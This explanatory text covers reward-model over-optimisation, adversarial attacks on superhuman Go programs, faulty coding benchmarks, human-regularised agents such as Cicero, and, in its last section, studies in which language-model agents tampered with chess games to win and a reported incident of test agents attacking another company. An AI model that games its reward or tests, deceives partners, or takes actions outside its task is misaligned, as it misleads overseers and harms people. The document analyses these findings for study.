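Checks like these can also work where no one knows the right answer. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse over time, which is impossible, and that GPT-3.5 was sometimes more willing to grant a suspect bail if he had committed more crimes. We can recognise these errors without knowing the future record or what a jailed suspect would have done if released. But passing such checks is weak evidence of being right, because an engine that called every position a draw would pass all four chess tests in the table.

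### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go provides the clearest evidence of what happens when something searches for a system's errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it considered ten million continuations per move, far more than it needs to surpass every human player.

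The attacking program beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats as long as they play normally. Ratings can't represent such a cycle, so KataGo's very high rating didn't reveal the weakness. Human experts later learned to exploit the same weakness without a computer's help, and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

KataGo, like AlphaZero, learned from games against itself. Training adjusts its estimate *v* of the result to reduce

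(*z* − *v*)²,

where *z* is the actual result. The true verdict therefore keeps correcting the estimate, which is a great advantage over training on opinions. But it can correct the estimate only in positions that come up when KataGo plays itself, and KataGo has no reason to steer the game towards positions that it doesn't know it misjudges.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines three attempts to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added positions from known attacks to its training. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won 92% of games. A May 2024 version of KataGo with more of this training still lost 56% of games to a new attacker, even when KataGo searched very heavily.

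The researchers then put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist it. The final version beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, won 81% of games against it. More search cut this attacker's win rate to 4%, but the last attacker in the series won 42% of games even against very heavy search. The researchers also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the old type. It lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it.

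Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack is easy. They could not produce a defence that held against new attacks, and they expect this to be harder still in open-ended settings. In Go, an opponent looks for flaws in order to make the program fail, but training can also find flaws when there is no opponent. For example, a train-scheduling program that is rewarded for a high punctuality score will find flaws in the score without any hostile purpose.

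In Go, the result of the game also provides a check that the train company may lack. KataGo lost the games, so the researchers knew at once that its estimates were wrong. Some of the work on skill-compatible chess has the same check. The expector that Hamade and colleagues built chose its moves by Leela's estimates, but they judged it by its game results, so an error in the estimates could not make it look better than it was.

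### When a learned proxy replaces the result

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores often have no better measure to check those scores against. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise such a proxy before the results get worse. They described the problem using Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

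Tracking the true reward would have required people to rate a huge number of answers, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the one it scored higher was always labelled as better. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict the gold model's choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

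The simpler of their two optimisation methods is called best-of-*n*. The language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With a larger *n*, the proxy has more influence over what the user sees.

Gao and colleagues measured that influence by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a new policy has moved from an old one. For each answer, compare how likely the new policy is to give it with how likely the old one was, and take the logarithm of the ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and grows as the new one favours answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-*n*,

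KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen for convenience and not taken from the experiment. The reward is then highest at *d* = α/(2β) = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and *n* is about 147.

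| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better here than choosing from four, and it requires generating 15,000 times as many. The developer wouldn't notice, because the proxy's score keeps rising all the way down the table. They would need to see the last column to know to stop at 147.

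The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. It produced a similar rise and fall, with the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

The methods can't be compared directly at the same *d* using the two formulas. Reinforcement learning changes the model in many ways that affect neither score, so it needs a much larger KL divergence than the other method to achieve the same improvement.

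### Why the true reward falls

A proxy with only random errors would be safe to optimise, though the true reward would grow more slowly than the score. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the true reward then rises by half as much as the score, and the rest of the gain is noise.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and a language model can then raise its score by rambling. Similarly, a school that hires teachers by interview will probably pick the better teacher from two applicants, but from 2,000 it may pick someone who has studied how to do well in interviews.

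KataGo's weakness is similar. Its estimates were excellent in the positions it had trained on, and the attacker won by leading it into positions it had not trained on. But KataGo's developer could add the new positions to its training with their true results, whereas a reward model needs someone to judge the new answers.

Larger proxies made smaller errors, and β fell steadily as proxy size increased. More comparisons also helped, but proxies given fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, did not improve the true reward at any given distance from that point and had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

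Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and replace the proxy. If *k* proxies each cover a distance *d*/*k*, and α and β stay the same, the final reward is

*k* · (*d*/*k*)(α − β ln(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(α − β ln *d*) + β*d* ln *k*.

The last term is the gain from replacing the proxy. It grows with the logarithm of *k*, so going from one proxy to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also says that retraining slows the problem, with diminishing returns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends scoring each answer with several reward models and treating disagreement between them as a warning.

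The experiment's ground truth was itself a reward model, so it measured how well one model stands in for another, which is a major limitation for goal alignment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want, and cite Armstrong and Mindermann on how hard that gap is to close. The language models in the experiment were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues caution that stronger systems might not follow the same curves.

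### Later measurements of over-optimisation

The same rise and fall has also appeared with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied techniques that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences, still rose and then fell, and the curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. For best-of-*n* and some related methods, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites theoretical work showing that, under broad conditions, quality will inevitably improve at first and then decline.

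Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If people have made *M* comparisons, and training may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most *K*, then the greatest possible gain in true reward is about

σ √(2 · min{*K*, ln(*pM*)}),

where σ measures how much answers vary in quality and *p* is the share of all answers that would suit a given prompt.

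In their theoretical model, *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the policy has learned nothing about the rest. It can do no better than choose the best suitable answer it knows about. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of *N* answers beats the average by about σ√(2 ln *N*), which grows very slowly with *N*. By the same formula, once *K* exceeds ln(*pM*), further training can only exploit errors in the proxy, so a developer needs ten times as much data to justify each fixed increase in *K*.

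Aouad and colleagues varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The formula closely fitted the highest true reward at each *M*. For the smallest proxies, a curve that rises with ln *M* instead of its square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. If the gain were proportional to √(ln *M*), the 500-fold increase in data would have raised it by only 40%.

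They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences. If it also holds for those preferences, it describes a disadvantage of working outside games. A Go program can produce more true results by playing itself overnight, but a company has to pay people to make more comparisons, and each additional comparison helps less than the last.

### Proofs and programs

Some work outside games is also easy to check. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the rules. This check is about as reliable as a chess result. But a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

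Computer code seems almost as easy to check, because developers can run it against tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 problems that programmers reported in real software projects. An AI model reads each report and changes the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies tests that the model can't see. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of them had serious faults, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", though the problem description never mentioned that name.

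The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of all 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. If the 82 faulty problems are practically impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so they had little room left to improve. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some problems or their solutions from its training. A higher score could come from better recall without any improvement in programming.

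OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. In one, AI agents helped a researcher, who made the final decision, identify 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In the other, experienced software engineers identified 249 (34.1%). An earlier independent audit posted on a forum, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

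The best score on these tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. OpenAI's lower count of broken tasks left 531 sound ones, so even a model that solved all of those must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks have tests that accept an incomplete solution, so some of these passes may have been undeserved. Others may have come from guessing or remembering what the hidden tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

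Running the tests was easy, since a computer does it in minutes and always gets the same answer. But the tests are a proxy for working software, and someone had to decide what they should require, whereas the rules of chess define what counts as winning.

### People and models as judges

Essays, business plans and medical advice have no tests to run, so developers rely on the opinions of people or other models. The coding audits are a useful measure of how reliable such opinions are, because the experts were judging something fairly concrete. Before OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each problem to remove faulty ones. The 2026 audit, with at least six engineers per problem, still found about 82 faulty problems. At least one in six of the problems the first reviewers approved was therefore faulty, although they had the code, the tests and a correct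 solution in front of them.

Agents and engineers also reached somewhat different verdicts on SWE-bench Pro. When the agents' review identified a type of fault, the engineers' judgments matched in 74% of cases. The largest difference was over tests that let incomplete work through, which the engineers found in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. It is worrying for an automated judge to miss this fault, because wrongly accepting bad work raises the score instead of producing the complaints that follow when a test rejects good work.

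Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right either. The language models in *TaP* agreed with each other more often than people did, but judges who share a bias will also agree. Checking their judgments requires a separate source of truth, which open-ended work often lacks.

A judge that does well on a fixed set of examples may still do badly when a model is trained against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies judges that write out a verdict, sometimes with reasons, instead of giving only a score. It notes that several earlier evaluations already distinguish a judge's accuracy on fixed examples from the quality of the policy trained on its verdicts. Accuracy and policy quality are probably related. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies which predict preferences equally well also withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size.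 But KataGo would have done extremely well on any fixed set of positions from ordinary games. To learn how far to trust a judge, a developer has to train a model against it and then have the results examined by someone the model was not trained to please.

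## Trials of human-like agents in Diplomacy, driving and language models

Reward models make their worst mistakes on answers unlike those in their training data, so one precaution is to keep a system's behaviour close to human behaviour. Human regularisation does this through training or search that rewards success and penalises departures from what people do. It requires an estimate of how good each action is and a record of how people act, both of which are available for chess. Researchers have also applied the method to negotiation and simulated driving, and developers use a version of it to train language models, where such estimates and records are much less reliable.

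### How the penalty works

Let τ(*a*) be the probability that people take action *a* in some situation, and *Q*(*a*) the action's estimated value. The method looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ).

The first term is the average value of the policy's choices. The second is a charge for differing from people, measured by KL divergence, and λ sets how high the charge is. The solution is

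π(*a*) = τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution π\*. With a little algebra, the objective for any policy π becomes λ ln *Z* − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no other policy does as well as π\*.

Suppose a player has three possible moves. People choose them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the moves have estimated values of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70.

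| Policy | First move | Second move | Third move | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.535 |
| λ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.539 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.594 |

At λ = 1 the policy is almost the same as people's. At λ = 0.1 the best move becomes the most likely one, although people play it only one time in ten. A move that people never make has zero probability at any λ, however good it is.

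### Chess and Go

A program that only imitates people can be weaker than they are. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) estimated that the strongest Maia model played hundreds of rating points below the people it learned from, except in very fast games. They suggested that strong players plan ahead, which pure imitation captures poorly.

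They therefore added a tree search that starts from Maia's move probabilities and shifts towards moves that turn out well. This is a form of human regularisation, but its penalty differs slightly from the one above, and the formula for π holds only approximately. With the best settings, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated 1100 and from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900. In Go, it rose from 57.8% to 58.5% for professionals. With the weakest pull towards Maia they tried, accuracy for players rated 1100 fell to 47.4%. They argue that search had hurt prediction in 2020 because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ran it with a standard engine's settings.

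The search also made the programs much stronger. At some settings that improved accuracy, the program with search won more than 85% of its games against the same program without it. Jacob and colleagues did not test it against people. Hamade and colleagues' tree agent uses the same combination of Maia and search. Carlson notes that in Go, KataGo can now combine its own search with a network that imitates people.

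### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy shares most of the properties of chess. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, the rules cover every case, and whoever controls 18 centres wins. But everyone moves at once, and one player's units can support another's, so players need allies to win.

In a two-player game like chess, a program that learns by playing itself can in principle find a policy that no opponent beats on average. Self-play loses that guarantee when players have to cooperate, because many conventions for cooperating could work and people use only some of them. For example, DORA, a program trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in the full game unless the other players were copies of itself (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement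 Learning and Planning*).

Jacob and colleagues had already tried human regularisation in the version of Diplomacy without messages, where players can signal only through their moves. At λ = 0.1, their program predicted people's orders as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than the same kind of search with no penalty for departing from human play. The small penalty helped because the other players played like people.

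Bakhtin and colleagues then used the penalty throughout training to build two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. They ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, human or machine, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
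|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards people | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best reply to imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

Seven equal players would each average 14.3%. Each agent played only 50 games, and Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or show a clear difference between it and BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is better supported, at nearly three times its standard error. Three expert players who didn't know which agent was which also judged the agents' games, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

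Diplodocus is less constrained by human behaviour than this may suggest. It models the other players as having a range of λ values, some of them high, but after the first turn it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. If values are shares of the final score, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point multiplies a move's odds by *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. Human play still affects which moves the agent considers and how it values positions, but its final choice of move is close to pure maximisation. It seems to do well with people mainly because it predicts that they will act like people, much as Hamade's expector did with Maia.

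### Cicero's promises

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, an agent from Meta that negotiates in English. Its language model learned from nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 games between people. A planner predicts each player's move with the formula above, using a τ that depends on the conversation as well as the board. It then chooses Cicero's move, and the language model writes messages to fit the plan.

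Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than once. The researchers did not tell the opponents that they were playing against an AI.

Cicero's makers call it "largely honest and helpful" because each message reflects its plan at that moment. But it recalculates its plans after every message, and what it has already said constrains it only weakly. It chooses its final move *a* to maximise *Q*(*a*) + λ ln τ(*a*), with λ = 0.003. Suppose that, after a given conversation, people would keep a promise 100 times as often as they would break it. If values are again shares of the final score, Cicero would break the promise for any gain above 0.003 × ln 100, or about 1.4 percentage points. Another part of the program blocks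 messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one that reveals an attack to the victim, so Cicero can hide its plans from a neighbour without lying.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later tested Cicero with people who knew they might be talking to a machine. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other places. The players marked every message they received as true or a lie, and recorded their planned moves before each round of talks so the researchers could see who had persuaded whom.

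| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 10.9% | 21.1% |

By this measure Cicero broke its word half as often as people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other. The figures for broken commitments are unreliable because only about half the cases the researchers' software detected were real. The figures for suspicion are more reliable because they come directly from the players, though the players may have reacted to playing a machine as much as to anything it wrote.

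Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, though they held 99 of the 168 places and so would have won about 14 by chance. They still ended with more supply centres on average than people playing the same country. Their messages may have contributed little to this. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, those that could discuss moves gained only 0.2 more centres than those that sent random messages, and the true effect could have been zero. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins by tactics and has not mastered the cooperative side of the game.

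Good players of Diplomacy sometimes lie, so a perfect imitation of them would lie too. Cicero's developers wanted it to be more honest than its data. They achieved this by tying its messages to its plans and by using games where players seemed truthful to train the model that infers players' intentions. The penalty for departing from human behaviour could not have achieved this.

### Cooking with a stranger

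Diplomacy players have reasons to mislead each other, but coordination can fail even when partners have no such reason. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together. When paired with a model of human play, they did much worse than agents designed for that model. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. The agents designed for the human model gained mostly by adapting to what their partner was doing.

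A shared score doesn't guarantee a shared goal either. The opening example in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) is a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. Their partner is an agent that knows the rules and scoring perfectly but has trained only with partners pursuing the highest score. It ignores the person's preference and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless.

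Some researchers train agents with artificial partners that follow many different conventions, to prepare them for unfamiliar people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people, and only the one trained this way scored higher than an expert human partner. The *p*-value was 0.045, which is weak evidence given that this agent was the best of four. If the result holds up, training with varied artificial partners could replace some of the human data.

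### Driving among recorded people

Nobody has written a complete scoring rule for good driving. A reward for arriving without a crash doesn't specify which side of the road to use or how close to pass another car. Agents that train only with copies of themselves may learn habits that work with those copies but alarm other people on the road.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, used human data to fill these gaps. Their simulated cars earned a reward only for reaching a destination, and a penalty kept them near a policy that imitated 30 minutes of real driving. The cars trained on 200 nine-second traffic scenes and were then tested on 10,000 new ones, in which the other vehicles repeated the movements of real traffic. Cars trained with the penalty reached their destination 76.3% of the time and collided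 14.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% and 27.3% for cars trained without it. The paper's headline success rate of 93% comes from easier conditions, in which the cars drove among copies of themselves in the scenes they had trained on.

A successor, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), used far more simulated practice, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. It also added a penalty for crashing or leaving the road, and varied the amount of human data. The table gives the results in new scenes with recorded traffic.

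| Human driving used | All collisions | Collisions the car caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, mainly imitation | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With half an hour of human data, the car caused two thirds fewer collisions, and more data helped little. Ten minutes was not enough, and total collisions rose. The last row shows a leading imitation method, which did worse than self-play combined with half an hour of human data, despite learning from about 2,500 times as much human driving.

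Neither study put the cars among live drivers. Recorded cars can't brake for a car that hesitates and will run into it from behind, so the researchers count separately the collisions that the tested car caused. Recordings also can't show whether a person would find the car's behaviour confusing. Even the best collision rates are far from safe. At 0.7% per nine-second scene, a car would cause a collision about every 21 minutes. Real drivers would avoid some of these collisions, and the scenes may be harder than ordinary traffic. The results show an improvement in simulation, but they provide little evidence about whether the cars are ready for the road.

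Designers can supply the missing parts of the goal with human data or with hand-tuned rewards. Cornelisse and colleagues describe a system called GIGAFLOW that learned natural, cautious driving without human data, but its designers had to tune nine reward terms. The penalty made a chess program play more like a human when its goal was already complete, while in driving it stands in for part of the goal that the designers did not specify.

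### The same penalty in language models

Developers who train language models on human ratings commonly use the same objective. Here an action is a whole answer to a prompt, *Q* is the score from a reward model, and τ is the language model before this stage of training. The formula for the best policy is unchanged, but training can only approximate it because there are too many possible answers to sum over.

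Maia's τ describes what players of a known strength did in the position on the board. A pretrained language model has learned from text by novelists, advertisers, doctors and people arguing online, and most of these writers were not answering a stranger's request. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, which brings τ closer to the behaviour they want. But much of the work software agents do has no large record of people doing it in the same way, so staying near τ doesn't mean acting as a person would.

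The penalty is still useful. It keeps answers readable and varied, and discourages the strange text that a reward model may happen to score highly. It also limits how far the model can move. The best policy must do at least as well on the objective as τ itself, which means that

KL(π ‖ τ) ≤ (average score under π − average score under τ) / λ.

If scores lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.1, the divergence can't exceed 10.

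Keeping the model close to the original doesn't make its answers good. Suppose the three moves in the earlier example are three answers, and the reward model scores the third at 0.70 when it is worth only 0.20. The original model's answers are then worth 0.485 on average. With λ = 1 the average is 0.480, and with λ = 0.1 it falls to 0.393, although the average of the reward model's scores is 0.594. The penalty limits the harm only by limiting how much the model uses the score, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early.

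Training can also make rare answers common. With the same λ and range of scores, it can multiply an answer's probability by up to *e*<sup>10</sup>. An answer that the original model gave one time in a million could then make up 2% of its answers, if the reward model scored it far above nearly everything else.

KL divergence also does not measure consequences. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant opens half its messages with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and training changes the split to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.37. Suppose training also raises the chance of a tenfold error in a dose from 0.1% to 1%. That adds only 0.014, so the penalty for the new greeting is 26 times as large. This matters less in a board game, because *Q* already includes a move's effect on the result. In a pharmacy, the reward model would have to recognise the wrong dose.

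### Keeping people's faults

If people drive too close to the car in front, an agent that has to stay near human behaviour may do the same. The experiments suggest that this depends on whether the fault lowers the agent's reward. In chess, regularised search beat the human-imitation model it started from and also predicted human moves better, because *Q* lowers the probability of losing moves. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found something similar in driving. Their reconstructions of human driving were imperfect, and cars that replayed them left the road more than 12% of the time. Agents trained with the penalty for departing from human behaviour did not copy most of these errors, and left the road 3.5% of the time when they drove among copies of themselves in the training scenes.

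In new scenes with recorded traffic, the regularised cars left the road 9.3% of the time, against 7.0% for the unregularised ones. In the 2026 study, the rate rose from 0.6% to 1.4% when 30 minutes of human data were added, even though the reward now directly punished leaving the road. Neither comparison proves that the human data caused the extra errors, but both are consistent with a penalty that pulls the cars towards flawed examples.

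Nothing counters a fault that the reward leaves out. A driver who follows too closely without crashing loses nothing under these rewards, so the penalty for departing from human behaviour favours the habit if the people in the data had it. The penalty favours good habits in the same way, such as slowing down near a school. In a language model, the reward may also favour the fault. If raters like confident answers and the original model learned from confident writers, both the reward and the penalty favour overconfidence.

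The penalty also limits improvements. Suppose only one doctor in ten prescribes the best of three drugs, and the numbers are those in the first table. At λ = 1, an assistant would recommend that drug 12% of the time. A lower λ would help these patients, but it would also give more weight to any error in the estimated values. Jacob and colleagues could choose λ by trying several settings and counting correct predictions and wins. A hospital could count how often the assistant agreed with its doctors, but it would have to follow the patients to learn whether departing from the doctors' choices had helped.

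## Tests and incidents in which agents acted outside the rules

The chess programs that researchers trained to predict moves or help weaker partners could not have cheated, because the software around them accepted only legal moves. A language-model agent that plays chess through a computer's command line has no such limit, and several studies have found that agents told to win sometimes tamper with the game. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. Unclear instructions may explain some of the chess results but not the attack, because agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

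### How a chess program is confined

AlphaZero taught itself to play well, but its makers gave it the rules. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it used them to work out which position follows each move, when a game is over and who has won. The neural network in such a program gives a raw score ℓ(*a*) to every move in a fixed list, including moves that are illegal in the current position. The program then discards the illegal ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Xiangqi Player with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes a program for Chinese chess that has a separate function for this step. A common way to turn the remaining scores into probabilities is

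π(*a* | *s*) = exp(ℓ(*a*)) / Σ<sub>*b* ∈ *A*(*s*)</sub> exp(ℓ(*b*)),

where the sum covers only the legal moves *A*(*s*), and every other move has probability zero.

Suppose the network gives an illegal move a score of 5 and the only two legal moves scores of 2 and 1. Without the filter, the program would choose the illegal move 94% of the time. With the filter, it chooses the two legal moves 73% and 27% of the time. It never plays an illegal move, so someone who saw only its moves could not tell what the network would do without the filter.

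A board-game program can make only the moves that the rules permit. People playing on a physical board can cheat, for instance by moving a piece while their opponent is away. An agent that can type commands into a computer has far more ways to do something that isn't permitted. There are about 4 × 10<sup>39</sup> strings of 20 keyboard characters, and although most of them do nothing, nobody could go through the rest and mark which ones the user would allow. Go has far more positions than that, but its rules cover them all, whereas the agent has no rule that separates permitted commands from the others.

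A computer's access controls block only what an administrator remembered to block, so they may allow commands that the rules forbid. Similarly, a cleaner whose key opens every office in a building knows that she may not read the files inside, although no lock prevents it.

Researchers can confine a general model too, if the task is narrow enough. In *LLM Chess* (2025), a language model can only look at the board, ask for the legal moves and make a move, and a program between the model and the game checks each reply. The same model could be harmless in this setup and tamper with the game in a less restricted one, so confinement depends at least as much on how a model is connected to its surroundings as on the model itself.

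### Palisade's chess test

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave language models a much less restricted way to play. The models entered their moves through a command line, which they could also use for other things (Morris, 2025, *Sore loser*). The researchers told seven models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them, and ran hundreds of trials with each. Time reported the results in February 2025.

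OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37% of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. They changed the stored game or used a chess engine to choose their moves. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its trials, which is about one in six of those in which it tried. In one trial, while losing, it reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". The other five models, including OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini, did not interfere unless the researchers gave them hints.

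These percentages are approximate. AI companies change their models without telling users, and o1-preview had interfered more often in preliminary tests that were left out of the final figures. Heavy demand made DeepSeek's service unstable during the study, which may have worsened R1's performance. Researchers can repeat an experiment with Stockfish by downloading the same version, but they may be unable to get the same version of a commercial language model.

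Palisade Research later repeated the test with OpenAI's o3, which interfered more often. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, reports that it did so in 88% of runs. The rate therefore fell from o1-preview, which interfered often, to o1, which never did without a hint, and then rose with o3.

### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Critics objected that Palisade had set an ambiguous task and then treated one reading of it as misconduct. Palisade told the models to win against a powerful engine, explained how to submit moves and invited them to look around. It didn't mention a tournament or a test of chess skill, and it left the game's files unprotected. A programmer who wants to see how Stockfish handles a lost position might edit those files, and nobody would call it cheating. The models also had no realistic chance of winning by ordinary play, so a reasonable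 person might have taken the task for a puzzle with an unconventional solution.

One critic compared the models to landscapers whose client tells them to clear up some scattered branches. The client would have reason to worry about them if they also demolished a white gazebo, but if they cleared away an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, it would show only that his instructions were poor.

Palisade's defenders replied that the models had learned the rules of chess and that nearly everyone who asks for a game expects both sides to follow them. They pointed out that most of the models, given the same instructions, didn't interfere. They also expected people to give agents equally loose instructions in ordinary work, along with broad access to their computers.

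The other models' behaviour is only a partly convincing defence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not have thought of interfering, since they did try it after the researchers hinted that ordinary play would fail. That explanation is less likely for o1, which was more capable than o1-preview. OpenAI may have trained o1 to be more honest in general, or only patched this particular behaviour, and the study can't show which.

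A later experiment partly supports the critics. *CheatBench* (2026) repeated a chess test by Goodhart Labs in which an agent could reach a chess engine from its workspace, and asking that engine for help counted as cheating. The original instructions said the test measured the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. When the researchers changed that sentence to say that it measured chess ability "with other players", cheating fell sharply in both models tested and stopped in one, Anthropic's Fable.

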